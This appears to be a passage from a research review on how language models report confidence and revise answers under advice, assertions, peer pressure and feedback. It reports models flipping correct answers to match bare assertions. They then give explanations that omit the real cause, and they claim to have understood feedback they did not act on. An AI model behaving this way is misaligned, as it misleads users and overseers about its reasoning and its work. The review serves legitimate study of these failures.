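Their probe was good at identifying questions the model could answer, but worse at choosing among several answers to the same question (AUROC of about 0.65). Deciding whether to keep an initial answer or accept a revised one requires the second ability. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was only about as accurate as a majority vote.

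### What trained confidence learns to track

Even after a model is trained to report its confidence, some errors may go unreported. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy before training, while confidence read from the activations after training had a correlation of 0.73.

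This confidence tracked accuracy more closely on questions close to the training data, but on more distant subjects it more closely tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option, whether right or wrong. When Qwen3.5-9B was tested on arithmetic questions similar to those in training, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained on some medical subjects and tested on others, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

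Consistency is useful because models tend to be consistent when they know the answer. But like agreement among samples, it doesn't reveal mistakes that the model makes every time. On multiple-choice questions, Xi and colleagues found that the probe still gave an average confidence of 0.67 when the model chose the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. Revision guided by these scores would tend to leave such errors uncorrected.

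Training data can also distort the confidence a model reports. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a preregistered attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence. The researcher sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching wrong answers, the plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was correct.

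That filter removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. The model learned to state 95% confidence almost every time, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Training on all 2,000 questions, a change made after the failure, raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from matching each target to its question. But the model's stated confidence was now almost always 5% or 95%. Answers given at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those given at 95% were right 77.1% of the time. Accuracy was still only 49.7%. Training on the filtered set had lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, so the wrong answers in the larger set were probably not the main cause.

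A safer design keeps the low-confidence examples without teaching the model to imitate their mistakes. The method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains confidence on all responses, but trains reasoning and answers only on the correct ones. However, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after calibration training, right and wrong answers often share the same few written confidence values. It proposes using the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead.

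Better confidence reports can also save computation without improving answers. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), models trained to predict their confidence wrote shorter reasoning, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

### Acting on the activations directly

A system with access to a model's activations can use them instead of the model's own report. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) used a probe to decide when a model should interrupt its solution to a mathematics problem. The model wrote several questions about its partial solution, and the probe estimated from the activations how likely each question was to lead to a correct answer. If the lowest estimate was 0.6 or less, a second copy of the model answered the most promising question, and the first copy rewrote its latest step. Both copies had the same information, so the exchange added no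 outside evidence.

The probe's estimates matched actual success reasonably well, but the interruptions were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one. For Qwen3-14B without its extended reasoning mode, accuracy went from 88.5% to 89.1% on competition problems and from 96.0% to 95.4% on GSM8K, differences small enough to be noise. Interruptions were most likely to succeed on problems the model already solved consistently without them.

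## When an explicit message outweighs what the model knows

A model's activations can contain better information about an answer than its stated confidence does, yet text in the prompt may still determine what the model writes. Most of the evidence concerns advice, reminders and answers attributed to other people or models. None of the experiments tested the effect of showing a model its own confidence, so applying their results to confidence feedback is an inference.

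### Advice with a stated accuracy

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked language models questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, first answered 2,000 of these questions. In a second prompt, the researchers told it that another language model had answered the same question, and they gave that model's accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its answer and accuracy.

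The second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". When the answer was hidden, Gemma had no record of its earlier choice, a condition researchers can't create with people.

Seeing its first answer made Gemma much less likely to change it. Across all types of advice, Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when they were shown. Under opposing advice, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer. With blank advice and the answer hidden, the reported averages imply that it gave a different answer about 12% of the time, because of random sampling and the altered prompt.

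Seeing an answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer added no information about latitudes. But Gemma didn't simply copy the answer it saw. In an easier task, it had to pick the even number out of two. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers.

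When the prompt attributed the earlier answer to another model, Gemma no longer favoured that answer when it was visible, changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a model has no explicit way to recognise text it wrote. The label in the prompt therefore seems to matter more than who wrote the answer, and a revision prompt that contains the words "your previous answer" may make the model reluctant to revise.

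GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured a visible answer. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all, so the researchers could not analyse it further.

### Overreacting to disagreement

Bayes' rule gives the ideal response to advice. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option A, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses B. The adviser would choose B 30% of the time if A were correct and 70% of the time if B were correct. The model's confidence in A should therefore become:

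(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

The model should keep A, with less confidence. If the adviser had chosen A, confidence should have risen to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%. Confidence should fall 17 points after disagreement and rise 10 after agreement, so a larger reaction to disagreement is not by itself a sign of bias.

Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared each change in confidence with the ideal change. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence changed 2.58 times as much as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as much as it should have after supporting advice. In the example, a change 2.58 times the ideal size would lower confidence in A from 80% to about 37%, and the model would wrongly switch to B.

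The confidence levels at which Gemma switched show the same overreaction. With two options, an ideal reasoner switches only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this rule with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
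| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually changed an answer in which it had 70% confidence when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin toss.

The researchers subtracted the boost Gemma got from seeing its first answer, and found that it still reacted to opposing advice about twice as strongly as ideal when that answer was visible. The two biases partly cancelled, so Gemma's final confidence was only 0.09 too high on average. The exact ratios depend on how the researchers rescaled Gemma's probabilities, and they calibrated this rescaling only on its first answers.

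### Assertions without a speaker

Advice combines a source with a proposed answer. Hu and Qu, whose plain request to double-check served earlier as a re-ask control, separated the two. After a model's first answer, they inserted six lines that asserted an answer and asked the question again. Some versions attributed the lines to people or experts. Another repeated "The answer is X" without naming a speaker.

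The table shows the harm rate when the lines named a wrong answer and the recovery rate when they named the correct one. The first two rows are controls with no named answer.

| Inserted text | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Assertion with no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
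| Named people in conversation | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Most of what looks like deference to others therefore also occurs with a bare assertion that mentions no one else. Compared with the bare assertion, the harm rate was 13 points higher with the expert panel and 9 points lower with numbered people.

The text had to name an answer the model could choose. When the lines asserted option E on a question whose options were A to D, the harm rate was 15.2%, in the same range as the controls. Text labeled as irrelevant still did harm. In a smaller test with two of the models, bare assertions had a harm rate of 97.0%, and introducing the same lines as an "unrelated random string" lowered it only to 52.0%. The assertion also didn't need to be repeated. In a similar test, a single bare assertion overturned 91.6% of correct answers, more than six identical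 ones did.

Some of the changes may reflect disruption rather than persuasion. Even when all six lines asserted the correct answer with no speaker named, 25.7% of initially correct answers became wrong. The six models had only 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may be less easily disrupted.

High initial confidence did little to protect answers from being overturned. Hu and Qu measured how well initial confidence predicted harmful flips in each combination of model and question set, and found a median AUROC of about 0.62, with a range from below chance to about 0.9. Even among answers with more than 99% initial confidence, the bare assertion overturned between 52% and 70%.

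Kumaran and colleagues found a much cleaner relationship, with sharp thresholds. But they fitted their curves to average rates for groups of answers with similar confidence, which hides the variation among individual answers. A gate has to decide on each answer, so the AUROC is more relevant.

Confidence didn't help identify the errors after the flip either. The models gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 0.92, up from 0.06, so a loop that recalculates confidence after each revision would treat most of these mistakes as settled. The models' explanations were also misleading. When Hu and Qu asked them to explain flips caused by bare assertions, 95.0% of the replies gave arguments about the question itself, and almost none mentioned the inserted text.

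### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

An earlier study, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), showed four of these models the answers of six simulated peers, who gave no reasons. In the baseline condition, three peers chose the correct answer and the other three each chose a different wrong answer. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, the harm rate rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six chose the correct answer, the recovery rate rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%. Measured by odds ratios, the first effect was about five times as large as the second.

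The baseline accounts for part of this difference. The correct answer already had more votes than any other, which raised the recovery rate and lowered the harm rate before the peers became unanimous. For example, Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Its harm rate rose by 91 points, from 4.1% to 95.5%, but its recovery rate rose by only 43, from 55.6% to 98.2%, because it started higher.

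Hu and Qu's later experiment is a fairer comparison because its re-ask control contained no answers. Relative to that control, the bare assertion raised the harm rate by 56.2 points and the recovery rate by 55.5. On average, the models were about equally easy to push in either direction, but individual models differed. Gemma-2-9B generally resisted peers, but wrong peers overturned 18.4% of its correct answers, while correct peers fixed only 5.0% of its errors. As Qu and colleagues acknowledge, the questions a model initially gets wrong are also likely to be harder.

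Authority labels were also unrelated to accuracy. When the number of peers with titles such as "research director" rose from one to five, the models moved towards those peers' answer about 30 points more often if it was correct and 28 points more often if it was wrong.

Asking for more thought made the models more resistant to correct peers as well as wrong ones. When peers were unanimously wrong, a request to think step by step cut the harm rate from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also reduced recoveries when peers were right. Adding a reflection step after the second answer cut the harm rate to 41.2% and the recovery rate with correct peers from 52.7% to 33.4%, mostly because the models returned to their first answers. Reassuring revision prompts produced the same trade-off between harmful flips and recoveries.

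### Reminders and roles

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Role-Guide and Self-Reflection*, found a similar sensitivity in a stronger model, GPT-4 turbo. They prompted the model to answer a question, reflect on its answer, then reflect again after a cue. The cue was either a bare reminder, such as "the answer is C", or the same statement attributed to someone, such as a teacher or classmate. The letter was correct in some runs and random in others, where it could still be right by chance.

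The questions covered English grammar and Chinese law. The table shows accuracy at the third step. Without any cue, accuracy after one reflection was 91.6% on grammar and 33.6% on law.

| Source of the letter | Grammar, correct letter | Grammar, random letter | Law, correct letter | Law, random letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 87.2% | 77.1% | 34.7% |
| Teacher or judge | 94.9% | 91.0% | 63.6% | 35.4% |
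| Classmate or lawyer | 93.7% | 90.7% | 52.5% | 38.8% |

The bare reminder had the most influence. Naming a source weakened that influence, as numbered people did in Hu and Qu's experiment. The more authoritative source had more influence than the less authoritative one. In law, the random letter did not lower accuracy compared with no cue, probably because GPT-4 turbo answered few questions correctly without one.

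These results don't isolate the cue's effect on revision. The prompt gave GPT-4 turbo all three steps in advance, and the model wrote its answers in a single response, so the cue could also influence the first answer. Replacing a correct letter with a random one in the bare reminder lowered first-step accuracy by 9.6 points in grammar and 35.2 in law.

Stated confidence rose with each step even when accuracy fell. On law questions, with a bare reminder and a random letter, accuracy fell from 38.5% to 37.1% and then 34.7%, while average confidence rose from 80% to 88% and then 94%. Feeding the 94% back would mean telling the model to trust answers that were wrong about two-thirds of the time.

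### Resisting correct feedback

Models can also fail to act on correct messages. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave Llama and Claude 3.7 models up to ten attempts at each problem. After a wrong answer, a helper model that knew the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the solution. Only wrong answers received feedback, so the loop could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below what the models could have achieved by using all the feedback. On AIME 2024 competition mathematics problems, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below this ceiling. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%.

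OpenAI's o4-mini classified Claude 3.7's remaining errors and attributed between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the test, to a failure to follow the feedback. The researchers call this resistance, but some of it looks more like inability. In one geometry problem, Llama 4 Scout was asked for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. It answered 1/4, but the correct answer was 1/2. After being told that the boundaries of the region were slanted lines, the model agreed, described how its approach had changed, and answered 1/4 again.

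In over 95% of cases, the models replied that they understood the feedback and would update. On multiplication in base 16, none got above 20% after ten rounds, although both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication. Confidence in the first answer probably doesn't explain that difference. The models may have been unable to do the base-16 calculation, much as some models could not make edits that a program had specified exactly.

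The evidence on whether confidence predicts resistance seems contradictory at first. According to the abstract, high-confidence answers resist correction. An appendix instead reports that initial confidence is a poor predictor of improvement. The two analyses measure different things:

| | Main analysis | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Agreement among 50 sampled answers | Token probability of the initial answer |
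| Time of measurement | With the feedback already in the prompt | Before any feedback |
| Improvement | Share of initial errors corrected | Change in accuracy |

The timing of the measurement probably matters most. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer in 50 samples taken after it reads the feedback, the feedback has already failed. The main analysis therefore partly measures resistance to feedback rather than predicting it.

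Different measures of improvement can also give different results. If accuracy in a group of questions rises from 95% to 98%, it has improved by 3 percentage points, but the number of errors has fallen by 60%. High-confidence answers are usually more accurate already, so they have less room to improve on the appendix's measure, however receptive the model is.

The appendix uses the more practical measure to decide in advance which answers to revise, because a program can calculate it from the first answer alone. On GPQA, improvement was greatest at moderate confidence. It varied little with confidence on MMLU and a harder version of it, and varied erratically on TriviaQA.

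### Training a model not to yield

If models give in too easily, a developer could train them to hold firm. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested what else this training changes. When a model's first answer was correct, they proposed a wrong alternative and asked, "Are you sure?" When it was wrong, they gave the model a reference note with relevant evidence.

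Before training, four small open models abandoned an average of 17.1% (Qwen3-8B) to 73.6% (Llama-3.2-3B) of their correct answers under pressure. The note led them to correct between 53.7% and 64.1% of their wrong answers. Presenting the same note as the user's own opinion lowered that share by 7 to 15 percentage points, so the source made some difference.

The researchers then trained the models on preference pairs that rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure. On fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B became 32.9 points less likely to yield. But it also became 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading the note, and 48.9 points less likely when the user presented the note. Training a model only to make justified updates could instead make it yield more often. On mathematics questions, this training made the same model 15.0 points more likely to use the evidence,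 but also 11.7 points more likely to yield.

Training a model to yield less did not always make it update less. On questions about little-known people and things, the training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 41.9 points and improved its updating by about 10. For three of the four models, the training reduced yielding on all four question sets. Updating fell in nine of those 12 cases, in at least one by only three points. For Qwen3-8B, which seldom yielded in the first place, the training failed on all four sets.

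Training on both behaviours together worked better. On the fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B then yielded 26.4 points less often and used evidence slightly more often, but 7 of the 16 combinations failed to improve on both behaviours. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components contribute to both yielding and justified updating, which may be why changing one without the other is hard.

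Zhao and colleagues had some success fine-tuning open models on a different kind of data, GPT-4 turbo responses that stayed correct or became correct, with steady or rising confidence. For Qwen-7B, on grammar questions similar to those in training, the accuracy gap between a teacher's correct and random letters shrank from 16.5 points to 4.6. The benefit of a correct letter over no cue also fell, from 11.6 points to 3.6, partly because the trained model already answered 91% of the questions correctly.

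### What carries over to confidence feedback

A message is most likely to override a model's own evidence when it gives an answer the model can adopt without further work, especially if the message looks like evidence. It has much less effect when acting on it requires a correction the model can't make. A model is more likely to keep its earlier answer when that answer is visible and labelled as its own. High initial confidence sometimes has the same effect, but it doesn't reliably prevent the model from changing any particular answer.

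A bare confidence score, such as 0.2, can give a model a reason to doubt a correct answer but no other answer to copy. The closest comparisons are therefore the neutral reminders and the invalid option, which had harm rates of 15% to 20%, rather than the bare assertion, which had a rate of 66.5%. Structured feedback can be riskier because it may include a wrong answer. If a model has correctly answered that Jefferson was the third president, and the feedback says it might have been Adams, the model may switch to Adams even if the grounds for doubt are weak.

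The reaction to advice also suggests that low scores will increase answer changes more than high scores reduce them. A forceful instruction to revise would probably add to the effect. This is the least certain of these inferences, because opposing advice in the two-option experiments always pointed to a particular alternative, which a low score may not do.

If a prompt presents an answer as the model's own and asks how confident the model is in it, the result may be too high, by about 0.2 in Gemma's case. Calculating confidence from the original response or from separate samples avoids this source of error.
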